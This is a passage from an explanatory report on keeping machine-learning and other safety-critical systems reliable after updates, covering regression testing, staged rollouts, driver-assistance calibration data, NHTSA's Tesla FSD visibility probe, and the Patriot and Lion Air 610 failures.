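Predicting which cases will regress is harder. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied six updates of small language models and found that no single warning sign worked across tasks and updates. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. Of the three examples they discuss, only one showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points on 164 programming problems, or about three problems. Going back to the old model also brings back its errors. In the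 worked example, using the old answer wherever the two versions disagree would restore 15 correct answers and lose 25.

### From the test bench to the whole fleet

Before release, engineers can run every new version on a fixed regression test set of cases that earlier versions handled correctly and that must not fail. With regression rates of 2% or more, a new version will hardly ever pass every case in a large set, so someone has to examine the failures and decide which are dangerous enough to stop the release. If developers keep adjusting the model until it passes the same set, the result becomes less informative, and they need fresh cases.

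Users can supply some of the test cases for comparing software versions. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* reports that 33 users in Moscow sent 8,406 responses about one system's results and disagreed with the system in 20.8% of them. Once a specialist has confirmed whether the user or the system was right, those cases can be added to the test set. Early tests of the same system also found faults in how it labelled and displayed its results, which a test of accuracy alone would have missed.

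The next step is to run the new version in the background while the system still acts on the old version's output. If the outputs are yes or no, the two versions disagree on every regression. In the worked example, specialists would find all 15 regressions by reviewing 40 cases instead of all 1,000. They would miss the 25 cases that both versions got wrong, but the update did not cause those errors. The main drawback is having to run two models at once, which is easier on a hospital server than in a car.

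*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a silent trial of a chest X-ray AI system at an NHS hospital trust before the system was first used there. Staff could not see the AI's results, which the team reviewed afterwards to choose the system's settings. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found that hospitals conduct and report silent trials in very different ways, without formal guidance.

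A silent run also cannot show how people respond to the new version, or what would have happened if a car had carried out the new version's braking commands. To find out, makers need a staged release, in which a small part of the fleet receives the update first.

Suppose a carmaker has a million cars that each cover 10,000 miles a year, and an update adds one unnecessary emergency stop per million miles. If every car receives the update at once, the fault will cause about 27 stops a day, or about 55 if the maker needs two days to recognise the problem and withdraw the update. If 1% of the cars receive it first, there is a 95% chance of at least one such stop within 11 days, and the expected number in that time is about three. The cars still running the old version provide a comparison, which matters because that version also sometimes brakes unnecessarily.

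A staged rollout works only for faults that somebody reports, and drivers may never learn that their car failed to detect a pedestrian who stepped out of the way in time. The first cars to get the update also have to be driven in the conditions where the fault appears.

Finally, the maker needs to be able to roll back an update by reinstalling the old version together with its own thresholds and settings. The Lunit comparison shows that a mismatch between threshold and version can cause problems. Rolling back also restores the errors that the update fixed, and it may be impossible if other equipment has changed since. *Beyond overall accuracy* recommends preparing a rollback plan in advance, along with a silent comparison, a new threshold and a lock that prevents unplanned updates.

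### When an update cannot wait

All these checks take time, which is a problem when the update closes a security hole. Attackers may be able to use the hole while engineers test the update, but if the engineers skip the tests, they put unverified software into a system that can injure people.

Delaying a software update can become more dangerous once the patch is public. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) reports that Google has found that attackers use AI to work backwards from a patch to the vulnerability it fixes. This makes organisations that have not yet installed the patch easier targets.

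A calculation with invented numbers helps to show when an operator should install a security patch before testing it fully. Suppose a week of testing would lower the chance that the patch causes a serious failure from 2% to 0.5%, and a successful attack would do ten times as much harm as such a failure. If the chance of a successful attack is 0.1% a day, waiting a week adds a 0.7% chance of an attack, which is as harmful as a 7% chance of a failure. Testing lowers the chance of a failure by only 1.5 percentage points, so the operator should patch at once. If the operator can make an attack 100 times less likely by disconnecting the system from outside networks, the added risk of waiting is equivalent to only a 0.07% chance of a failure, and testing first is the better choice. Isolating the system can give the operator time to test whenever the system can work safely without its connection.

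### The outages of November 2026

A series of technology failures in November 2026 drew attention to the risks of hurried patching. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report these causes:

| Date | Organisation | Cause given |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | A failed server upgrade, linked to a hidden defect in a network fix whose rollout began in the summer |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | A network malfunction, which stopped departures across the US for over four hours |
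| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug that affected internal hardware |
| 17 November | Apple | An internal update |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Scheduled maintenance, according to the agency |

Microsoft and Apple both traced their outages to changes in their own systems, so there is good evidence that updates carry risk. The evidence that urgent security patches were to blame is much weaker, and consists mainly of a statement about the NSA by Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence. Clayton told Fox News that some systems did "not come back up" after staff patched holes in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. The NSA itself mentioned only routine maintenance. Both accounts could be true, since staff may install urgent patches during planned maintenance.

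Microsoft did not say what its network fix was for, but a rollout that began in the summer does not seem rushed. The company said that AI had not caused the outage. The government and the companies found no evidence that the failures were connected or attackers had caused them. None of the stated causes involves a machine learning component, so the outages are evidence about updates to large computer systems in general.

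Microsoft's case also shows that a defect can get through a staged release, stay hidden for months after installation, and cause a failure only when another change triggers it.

### Patches that change the model's results

A patch to a software library, driver or operating system can change a neural network's results even if its weights stay the same. Because the network keeps running, the change can be less obvious than the November outages, when the systems stopped working.

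A software update can change a model's scores even when the model itself stays the same. One reason is that computers round numbers after each step, so the order of the steps can change the result. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the format cannot store the extra 1. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0. If the computer subtracts first and then adds 1, the answer is 1. A new library may add up a layer's numbers in a different order, and a new driver may choose another method for the same layer. The differences are usually tiny, but they can move a score from just above the decision threshold to just below it. A change in how a library decodes or resizes images can have a larger effect.

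An update can also change timing. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second leaves about 33 milliseconds to process each one. If a security patch slows processing from 30 to 35 milliseconds per picture, the program falls about 1.7 milliseconds further behind with each picture. Unless it skips some, it will be about half a second behind after ten seconds. The network's outputs will still be correct for each picture, but they will show where a pedestrian was half a second earlier, and a car at 70 km/h travels almost ten metres in that half second.

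The effects of a software patch are easier to test for than regressions after retraining, because a patch that leaves the model's weights alone should hardly change its scores. Engineers can run the same recorded images through the model before and after the patch and investigate any score that changes by more than a small tolerance. They need no labelled answers, so an automatic test can finish in hours. They should compare the raw scores as well as the final decisions, and run the test on the hardware used in operation, since another processor may round differently. They should also measure the slowest response times under full load, because an average can hide occasional long delays.

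The test also has to cover installation. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote model safety arguments for a UK defence research agency, separate the claim that a change is adequate from the claim that engineers have implemented and deployed it correctly. A fault-free patch can still leave a computer unable to restart, which Clayton said had happened at the NSA. Operators can reduce that risk by patching one of two redundant computers first and by keeping the old software ready. Reinstalling the old version reopens the security hole, so they should isolate the system first.

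## Insurance records and owner surveys of driver assistance

Track tests can show how a misaligned camera affects a car, but not how common misaligned cameras are. Nobody measures camera angles across a national fleet, so the available evidence comes from reports from owners who notice a fault, insurance claims for crashes and workshop bills for calibration.

### What owners reported after repairs

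In 2021 IIHS contacted more than 3,000 US owners of cars with front crash prevention (automatic emergency braking and collision warnings), blind spot detection or driver assistance cameras. Most had never needed a repair to these features. *Consumer experiences with crash avoidance feature repairs* (Mueller, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) analyses the answers of the nearly 500 who had. Insurers fund IIHS, so in effect they paid for the work. The IIHS announcement gives no response rate.

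About half of these owners had trouble with a feature after the repair. The share was about two-thirds when the repair involved a new windscreen, nearly three-quarters when it followed a crash, and under half when it was done for another reason, such as a product recall. Autobody News' *Inaugural Episode of Webinar Series Looks at IIHS’ Study of Issues Reported* reports that David Zuby, the institute's chief research officer, said in a talk that one owner in five had come in with crash damage. That is about 100 people, so chance alone could move the three-quarters figure by eight or nine points either way.

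IIHS did not ask what the problems were. Alexandra Mueller, who designed the survey, said in Autobody News' *IIHS Research Scientist* that they might affect safety or only be annoying, like false alarms. A problem after a repair doesn't mean the repair made the feature worse, since some features were already faulty beforehand. Zuby said that repairs generally improved them.

Among owners who had front crash prevention repaired, 70% of those who used an independent workshop reported problems, compared with 46% of those who went to a dealer. Mueller and colleagues found that independent workshops and dealers calibrated about equally often, so skipped calibrations are unlikely to explain the gap. Mueller pointed instead to dealers' training, tools and floor space.

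Some of the gap between independents and dealers may come from the kind of work each does, because product recalls usually go to dealers. Suppose both do equally good work, and at both, problems follow 70% of damage repairs and 40% of other jobs. If damage repairs make up 80% of the work at independents and 20% at dealers, then 64% of the independents' customers will report problems, compared with 46% of the dealers'.

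### Why owners of calibrated cars complained more

About two-thirds of the owners said their repair included calibration, and these owners reported more problems than the rest. Among owners whose repair followed a crash or windscreen damage and included calibration, about half said problems persisted. Mueller called calibration "the weakest link", and Zuby concluded that workshops were performing calibrations but doing them incorrectly.

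They may be right, since a sloping floor can easily spoil a calibration. But the survey cannot establish this, because workshops don't choose at random which cars to calibrate. IIHS notes that calibration is typically an early step in dealing with a feature that already malfunctions, so cars with persistent faults will tend to have more calibrations. Harder repairs probably need calibration more often too. Mueller and colleagues found the pattern specifically among damaged cars, so it isn't simply a difference between crashes and product recalls, but damage can still range from a cracked windscreen to a bent front end.

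The owners' information is also second-hand. Fewer than half said they completely understood the workshop's reasons for the repair, and few people can tell a calibration from a diagnostic scan.

Owners can report only the faults they notice. An owner will notice on the first drive if a lane warning sounds while the car is in the middle of its lane. If the emergency brake would start half a second late, the owner will find out only in an emergency, and perhaps not then, since hardly anyone knows when the brake should have started. An owner whose uncalibrated camera gives no warning would report a successful repair, which could explain part of the difference between calibrated and uncalibrated cars. The survey may also count many harmless faults while missing some of the dangerous ones. Zuby said that an error code was the least common reason for seeking a repair, and argued that carmakers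 could do more to make systems report their own faults.

### Claims from older Subarus and Hondas

Insurance claims do not depend on what the driver noticed. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which is affiliated with IIHS, found that Subaru's and Honda's crash avoidance systems reduced claims about as much in cars more than five years old as in newer ones. IIHS reports this in a single sentence, with no sample size or margin of error.

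HLDI usually compares otherwise identical models with and without the equipment. *How crash avoidance tech simultaneously raises and slashes repair costs* (Moore, 2026) reports results for cars from model years 2017 to 2022. Those with a bundle of driver assistance features had about 10% fewer claims for damage to the insured car and almost 40% fewer for damage to cars that the policyholder hit. The second figure is a better measure of emergency braking, which is mainly meant to keep a car from hitting the one ahead.

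Analysts can check whether the equipment becomes less effective with age by comparing claims for equipped and unequipped cars at different ages. If equipped cars have 40% fewer claims at two years old and still have 40% fewer at seven, the equipment has kept its benefit. Older cars may have more worn tyres and different drivers, but this applies to both groups, so the effects largely cancel out.

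The result is good evidence against a general decline, in which most cameras slowly lose their aim and most brakes become less useful, but much weaker evidence about a minority of badly repaired cars. In the IIHS survey, about 100 of the more than 3,000 owners had a feature repaired after a crash, and nearly three-quarters of those reported problems. Even if all those problems left the cars with no working system, this would affect only about 2.5% of the cars, and a 40% reduction in claims across the fleet would shrink to 39%.

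That change would be hard to detect. HLDI would need about 115,000 claims in each of four groups (newer and older cars, with and without the system) to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 39% from 40%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Yet each car that had lost its protection would have about 67% more of these claims than a car whose system worked. The owners' complaints and the steady claims record can therefore both be accurate.

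Claim counts also don't show whether crashes have become more severe. If a misaligned camera turns a 5 mph impact into a 20 mph one, the insurer still receives one claim. The average cost per claim might reveal the difference, but other things affect it. Moore reports that claims for damage to other people's cars cost about 15% more when the policyholder's car has crash avoidance equipment. Moore explains that the equipment prevents many cheap, low-speed crashes, so the remaining ones cost more on average.

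Results from two makes cannot be generalized to all others. An earlier HLDI comparison of Volvo, Subaru and Honda systems found that the benefits varied between systems for unclear reasons, according to The Day's *Front crash prevention systems significantly reduce insurance claim rates*. The systems' resistance to ageing could also vary. Moore's newer figures do not separate cars by age, so they do not help answer this question.

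### How many required calibrations never happen

The share of required calibrations that workshops skip depends on how many repairs needed one and how many got one. Insurers' records give a fair idea of how many got one. Estimates of how many needed one are largely guesswork, and most come from companies that sell calibration or calibration software.

Autobody News reports a figure from Scott Kaboos of Honda, based on a year of final repair appraisals that the claims software company CCC Intelligent Solutions collected for Hondas whose damage should have led to a calibration. Only 20% of the appraisals listed one. Kaboos inferred that the other 80% of the cars had not been calibrated, unless workshops had done the work for free. The article does not give the number of appraisals.

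Calibrations have become far more common on repair bills. Krumlauf (2025), in *The Current State of Calibrations*, reports from CCC's data that they appeared on 0.9% of US appraisals in 2017 and more than 23% in 2025. The share was 33% in programmes where insurers have agreements with particular workshops. Recamara, in *Calibration costs are reshaping auto physical damage claims*, reports that the insurance software company Enlyte found calibrations on 12.1% of estimates in 2022 and 34.7% in 2025.

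Recamara compares the 34.7% with an industry estimate, cited in Enlyte's report, that more than 60% of vehicles in "qualifying repairs" may need calibration. The two percentages may not describe the same cars, which weakens the inference, from dividing one by the other, that workshops skip about four in ten needed calibrations. If only half of all repair estimates were for qualifying repairs, about 30% of all repair estimates would need a calibration. That is less than the 34.7% that already list one, so the comparison would no longer suggest that workshops skip any. Enlyte's own article on the subject, *Auto Physical Damage* (Mandell, 2026), reports the growth in calibrations but gives no skip rate. The repair chain Caliber, relying on a commercial tool that identifies needed calibrations, says that 65% of collision repairs needed one at the start of 2026.

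Repair estimates and bills can lead analysts to undercount or overcount calibrations. Krumlauf reports that in the second quarter of 2025, workshops in the insurers' programmes added 54.5% of calibrations after the first estimate, so an analyst who looked only at first estimates would count more than half of them as missing. The Honda figure avoids this problem because it is based on final appraisals. A line on a bill, however, shows only that somebody charged for the work. The insurer of the Toyota Prius that braked for bridges had paid for a calibration that never took place.

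Revv, which sells software for identifying required calibrations, surveyed 300 US repair shops and found that 22% of vehicles needing calibration had left without it before the shops adopted tools like Revv's, according to FenderBender's *Revv Report Finds Only 21% of Shops Have Optimized Calibration Processes* (2025). The article gives no response rate. Revv's chief executive, Adi Bathla, has since described the problem as current, saying in Collision Repair's *Revv CEO on the ripple effects of rising complexity* that more than 20% of vehicles needing calibrations "are leaving shops without them".

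Revv has an interest in a high number, but the true number could still be higher, because a workshop that doesn't know a car needs calibration can't report having skipped it. Bathla blames most omissions on this lack of knowledge. Manufacturers' instructions also keep changing. The surveyed shops said that in 27% of driver assistance jobs, the procedure had changed since their last similar repair.

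In *Assessing Technician Capacity for ADAS Services in the Collision Repair Industry*, Wang, Zhang and Wu (2026) give a different account of who does the work. Their contractor interviewed managers and owners by phone and got 304 usable responses from a random list of 5,000 US body shops, about 6% of the list. They name no sponsor but thank two people at AirPro Diagnostics, a company in the trade, for advice.

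Only 12.5% of these shops calibrated cars themselves and 65% sent the work out, whereas 86% of Revv's shops did at least some calibration in-house. Part of the difference comes from the wording, since Revv's figure includes shops that calibrate one common model and send out the rest. Revv may also have reached shops that were more interested in calibration. Wang and colleagues consider their sample representative because its mix of business types resembles the industry's, but that doesn't show that the 6% have typical skills. Of the 304 shops, 232 had no dedicated specialist in driver assistance and only 42 had one with formal training from a carmaker.

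Neither survey measured whether the completed calibrations were correct. A routine diagnostic scan would not show this either, because it reads only the faults that the car's own electronics have recorded. Bathla says that a camera tilted by a millimetre can pass a scan. Krumlauf found that almost 70% of appraisals in 2025 included a scan, about three times the share that included a calibration. Many of the scanned cars may have had no sensor that needed aiming, but for those that did, the scan was a proof test that could miss a misaligned sensor.

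Direct evidence of failed calibrations comes mostly from people who already had a problem. ADAS Line's *UK ADAS Calibration Report 2026* (2026) covers 556 vehicle owners who contacted this British calibration company between September 2025 and April 2026. About 16% of them had just had a windscreen replaced by a firm that could not complete the calibration. Another 22% had a warning light but could not name a cause. Because all of them were seeking a calibration service, the percentages don't measure how common these problems are among British drivers in general. In the US, FenderBender's *Post-repair inspection study reveals 90% totaled, half with unrepaired structural damage* (2024) reports that inspectors commonly found missing calibrations, but visible flaws had prompted many such inspections.

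A better study would randomly sample repaired cars and measure where each sensor points. About 400 cars would be enough to estimate the share with misaligned sensors to within five percentage points. Inspectors would also have to record the size and direction of each error, since the Honda Civic tests suggest that both may matter.

### What hospitals and engineers report about monitoring

Hospitals at least have a large survey of their own practice. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) used answers that about 2,400 hospitals gave to the American Hospital Association in 2023. It found that 65% of the hospitals used predictive models, and 61% of those had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients' data. The other 39% relied on somebody else's evidence. The answers are self-reported, and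 a single check before installation would count as local evaluation, so the share that would notice a later decline is probably below 61%.

The evidence on engineers is thinner. For *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 machine learning engineers, some of whom worked on self-driving vehicles. The engineers described keeping old model versions to fall back on and adding simple rules to catch bad outputs, and complained that false alarms wore people out. Eighteen interviews are too few to show how common these practices are.

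## Accident investigations

Surveys and insurance claims can reveal a problem across many cars, but rarely its cause. Accident investigators start from one failure and work backwards through recordings, maintenance logs and tests of similar parts. The US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which concerns a machine learning system working from degraded camera images, is still open. Investigators have finished examining two older failures, of a Patriot missile battery in 1991 and a Boeing airliner in 2018. Both involved software without machine learning, but their causes are known in far more detail.

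### Tesla's Full Self-Driving in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must supervise it and remains responsible. It detects the road ahead using only cameras. On 17 October 2024 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, of about 2.4 million Teslas. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes four crashes in which a car with FSD engaged had entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian and another injured someone.

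On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, including the one that killed the pedestrian. By then the agency had narrowed the suspected fault to the degradation detection system, a runtime monitor that is supposed to recognise when the camera images have become too poor and warn the driver in time.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first stage, found that in the crashes reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers also revealed crashes in which FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. The monitor therefore failed when the driver needed it, which is a risk whenever a detector and its monitor depend on the same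 cameras.

Tesla developed the monitor when it began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone in mid-2021, and sent it to existing cars as a software update. NHTSA has since asked how many training images showed fog, glare or dust, and what threshold triggers an alert. These questions suggest that the monitor itself uses machine learning. If so, it could miss kinds of fog that were rare in its training data.

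### The update and the missing data

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla submitted its crash report to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the monitor the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. This claim is weak because the effect could have been only a slightly earlier alert before the same crash. Tesla claimed no effect on the other six.

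In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. When it opened the second stage, NHTSA said its concern covers both the monitor Tesla first deployed and the updated version.

Tesla also said in April 2025 that it had developed "direct photon counting", which it claimed eliminates degradation from glare. Even if this works as described, it would not obviously help in fog or dust, which can block light from an object before it reaches the lens.

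The true number of crashes may be higher than nine. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from identifying and analysing crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting over part of the period. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

NHTSA would not have found the problem from owner complaints. It listed none when it opened the engineering analysis, and it had learned of all nine crashes from manufacturers' reports or the media.

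### What NHTSA asked in July 2026

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), dated 2 July, made 24 numbered requests to Tesla, with answers due by 12 August. Several concern timing. For each kind of poor visibility, NHTSA asks how long the system takes to recognise the problem, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how much time passes before FSD disengages. These intervals would show whether a driver has a real chance to respond.

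NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024, and what tests the company ran on drivers' ability to notice the alert and respond. A less noticeable alert may make false alarms less annoying, but a driver looking at the road is also more likely to miss a real warning.

NHTSA also asks what Tesla has done since April 2023 to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the system miss more real hazards. It also asks Tesla to define "regressions", a term that appears often in the company's internal documents on the monitor's performance.

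NHTSA writes that the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening. It asks Tesla to explain 15 public statements, including a post by its chief executive, Elon Musk, saying that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions".

The request that drew the most attention was for messages and test records related to "Radar Saves Us", an internal document Tesla had submitted earlier. NHTSA considers the document particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. NHTSA's letter does not describe the document's contents, and the document's title alone is not evidence that Tesla knew removing the radar was dangerous.

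### Tesla's case for cameras alone

Musk has argued that conflicting data from different kinds of sensor confuse the system, and that this is riskier than relying on one kind. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an article that an AI generated from public information, adds that Tesla fitted its own high-precision radar to some cars but abandoned it, saying that the radar lowered the system's effective signal-to-noise ratio.

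快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), relaying a report by the US outlet Electrek, says that Tesla engineers had warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras, and that Musk overruled them. Musk reportedly acknowledged in private messages that combining high-resolution radar with cameras would be better than using cameras alone, but maintained that no satisfactory radar was available.

A disagreement between sensors can serve as a warning even when the car cannot determine which one is wrong. If a radar detects a stopped lorry and the camera does not, the disagreement is a reason to slow down and alert the driver. A car with only cameras has no such cross-check. Radar does not guarantee a good response, however, as the Nio in the German motoring club's fog tests had one and still reacted poorly. The nine crashes do not settle the argument over radar, because nobody has shown what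 the same cars would have done with one.

### Where the investigation stands

The investigation was still open in early December 2026. An engineering analysis typically precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, but NHTSA can also close one without further action. So far NHTSA has said only that the available data "raise concerns" and has not concluded that there is a defect.

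Some investigations of Tesla have ended without a recall. On the same day as its July request, NHTSA closed an evaluation of 695,000 Teslas over owners' reports that cars had slowed unexpectedly. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the agency cited a low demonstrated hazard. That evaluation had been at the preliminary stage since 2022, while the visibility case has moved past that stage.

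### The clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a US Patriot missile battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit an army barracks and killed 28 Americans. The Patriot's software was conventional. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, traces the failure to the way the software calculated time.

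After the radar first detected a possible Scud, the computer predicted where the missile would appear next and searched only that area, called the range gate. The prediction depended on the missile's speed and the time of the last detection. The clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, so the computer had to multiply the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has endless digits, as 1/3 does in decimal, so the computer's 24-bit registers could hold only an approximation.

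The stored value was therefore too small by one part in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, as the computer scientist Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, calculates. Each tick of the clock lost about 9.54 × 10⁻⁸ seconds. In 100 hours the clock ticks 3.6 million times, so the total error was:

3,600,000 × 9.54 × 10⁻⁸ ≈ 0.343 seconds

GAO's figures for the resulting shift assume a missile travelling at about 2,000 metres per second:

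| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Elsewhere GAO gives the Scud's speed as 3,750 mph, or about 1,680 metres per second, which would reduce the last figure to about 575 metres. Either shift was far too large for the Patriot to track the Scud. The system lost a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50%, which took about 20 hours of operation, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

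The rounding error should have been harmless by itself. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, which the computer finds by subtracting one time from the other. If both times are wrong by almost the same amount, most of the error cancels. Over ten seconds, the remaining error would move the gate by about two centimetres. But Skeel found that an earlier software change had introduced a more accurate way of converting the time. The program needed it in about half a dozen places, and the programmers had not inserted it in all of them. The computer was therefore subtracting an inaccurate time from an accurate one, which left the full error in place and made it dangerous.

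On 11 February, two weeks before the accident, the Army received Israeli data showing a 20% shift in the gate after eight hours. GAO notes that officials could have found the 20-hour limit by simple extrapolation, but they did not do the calculation because they assumed that nobody ran a Patriot for that long. The Army released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February it warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not specify how long.

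The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. The Seattle Times' *Patriot missile's tragic failure might have been averted* (1991) reports, citing Army documents, that the software had arrived in Saudi Arabia on 24 February. Both dates can be correct if it spent two days in transit within the country.

The crew could have corrected the clock without new software by switching the system off and on, which reset the clock to zero and took 60 to 90 seconds. Restarting every eight hours would have taken at most 18 minutes over 100 hours and kept the shift to about 55 metres. The Patriot might still have failed to stop the Scud, since Skeel mentions serious doubts about its ability to hit Scuds at all.

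### The sensor on Lion Air 610

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Indonesia's Lion Air crashed into the sea soon after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), describes how a wrongly calibrated sensor gave false readings to the flight control function MCAS. MCAS was also conventional software.

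The sensor measured the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle gets too high, the wing loses lift. When MCAS received a high reading during manual flight with the flaps up, it moved part of the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

Mechanics in Denpasar had replaced the left sensor the day before the crash because the old one was faulty. A Florida workshop, Xtra Aerospace, had repaired and calibrated the replacement a year earlier, using a different measuring instrument from the one named in the manual. The instrument had a "relative" setting that subtracted a fixed offset from every reading. Investigators showed that a technician who left it in this setting could calibrate a sensor 25° wrong, and that the sensor would still pass every test before its return to service because the tests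 used the same instrument in the same setting. KNKT concluded that Xtra had most likely miscalibrated the sensor, possibly because of this setting.

The installation test was a second chance to find the error. The mechanic moves the sensor's vane to its centre and to both ends of its travel, and reads the angle on a display in the aircraft. Boeing and US investigators repeated this test on another 737 MAX with a sensor that was about 33° wrong. At the centre position, the display showed −31.9°, outside the manual's limit of ±5°. Further testing confirmed that the method could also find an error of 20° or 21°, the size of the error on the Lion Air aircraft.

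The engineer in Denpasar did not record the test readings, although the maintenance company's manual required it. The engineer later supplied photographs of the display, but they were of a different aircraft. KNKT could not determine whether anyone had performed the test properly.

The fault appeared on the next flight, from Denpasar to Jakarta. The stall warning shook the captain's control column throughout the flight, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the crew switched off the motor that moved the tail. They landed safely, but in the log they recorded only a warning light and disagreeing airspeed and altitude readings, and did not mention the stall warning or that they had switched off the motor.

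Another alert, AOA DISAGREE, should have appeared because the two angle-of-attack sensors gave different readings, but Boeing had not enabled it correctly. Without it, the engineers in Jakarta followed the instructions for the symptoms in the log. They flushed the air-pressure system, cleaned an electrical connector, ran tests, which the systems passed, and released the aircraft.

The next morning's crew knew nothing about MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of their manuals and training. Flight data show that the system pushed the nose down 17 times in a little over four minutes. The captain kept correcting it, then handed control to the first officer, who did not correct it enough. By the end, holding the nose up required more than 100 pounds (45 kg) of force on the control column.

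KNKT lists nine contributing factors in chronological order, without ranking them. They include the calibration error, MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, and Boeing's mistaken assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond. Less than five months after the first crash, another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, also after a wrong angle reading.

### Which maintenance step could have helped

| | Tesla FSD | Patriot at Dhahran | Lion Air 610 |
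|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | Visibility, after a move to cameras alone | Running time, after an incomplete software change | The sensor, after a faulty calibration |
| Missing signal | A timely alert that the images had degraded | A stated limit on running hours | The AOA DISAGREE alert and a full log entry |
| Step that could have caught it | Testing the monitor in glare, fog and dust before each release | Restarting every few hours | Recording and checking the three test readings |

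The steps for the Patriot and Lion Air would have taken minutes, and the investigators had good evidence that they worked. The step for Tesla is only a suggestion, because nobody outside the company knows which tests it already runs. It is also a job for the manufacturer, because a workshop inspection would probably have found nothing to repair. NHTSA blames glare, fog and dust in its summaries and does not mention broken or misaligned cameras.

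The Lion Air aircraft carried the information needed to detect its sensor fault. At one moment the left angle-of-attack sensor read 18° and the right read −3°. A program that compared the two readings could have ignored both or stopped MCAS, but Boeing did not use the second sensor for this purpose. An engineer looking for similar weaknesses in a car could start by listing the measurements that the car collects but never compares.

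### Failures that nobody investigates

Dividing nine crashes by 3.2 million Teslas would not give a meaningful failure rate, because the crash count may be too low and many of the cars may seldom use FSD in fog. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode. That would help, but a useful rate also requires the distance driven in glare, fog and dust.

Outsiders know even less. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, question how much the public can learn from redacted federal crash records. In a June letter, Senator Markey's office (2026) accuses Tesla of promoting FSD with misleading statistics and criticises gaps in NHTSA's data collection.

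Investigators also hear mostly about failures that led to accidents. The flight from Denpasar had the same faulty sensor as the flight that crashed. KNKT later judged it a serious incident that should have prompted an investigation, but the airline's safety office did not process the crew's report until office hours the next day. If the engineers in Jakarta had replaced the sensor that night, few people would have heard of the fault.

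The same is true of drivers who take over from FSD in fog and brake in time. Counting these takeovers would show how often the monitor fails and how often drivers make up for it, but none of NHTSA's 24 requests to Tesla is for that count.

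## What the engineering standards require

Engineering standards set out how makers across whole industries should design, test, service and change safety-critical systems, whereas a maintenance manual covers one model of aircraft or car. Committees of specialists write the standards, and following them is voluntary unless a law or a contract requires it.

For a machine learning component in service, these standards together require specifying its inputs and operating conditions, setting test and calibration intervals, monitoring it, controlling changes and keeping the safety argument current. No single document covers all of this in detail, and several of the most relevant are unfinished.

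### Which documents apply, and which are finished

IEC 61508 is the parent standard for functional safety, which means keeping a system safe when its electronics or software malfunction. ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles. ISO 21448 covers cars that are unsafe even though every part works as designed, for example because the camera system cannot detect a pedestrian against a low sun. ISO/PAS 8800 (*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, 2024) extends both vehicle standards to AI. UL 4600 is an American standard for products that operate without human supervision, such as driverless taxis.

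| Document | Subject | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Malfunctions, any industry | 2010 edition current; final vote on the third edition closed on 13 November |
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions, road vehicles | 2018 edition current; vote on a draft of the new Part 8 runs to early January 2027 |
| ISO 21448 | Road vehicles that are unsafe without a malfunction | Published in 2022 |
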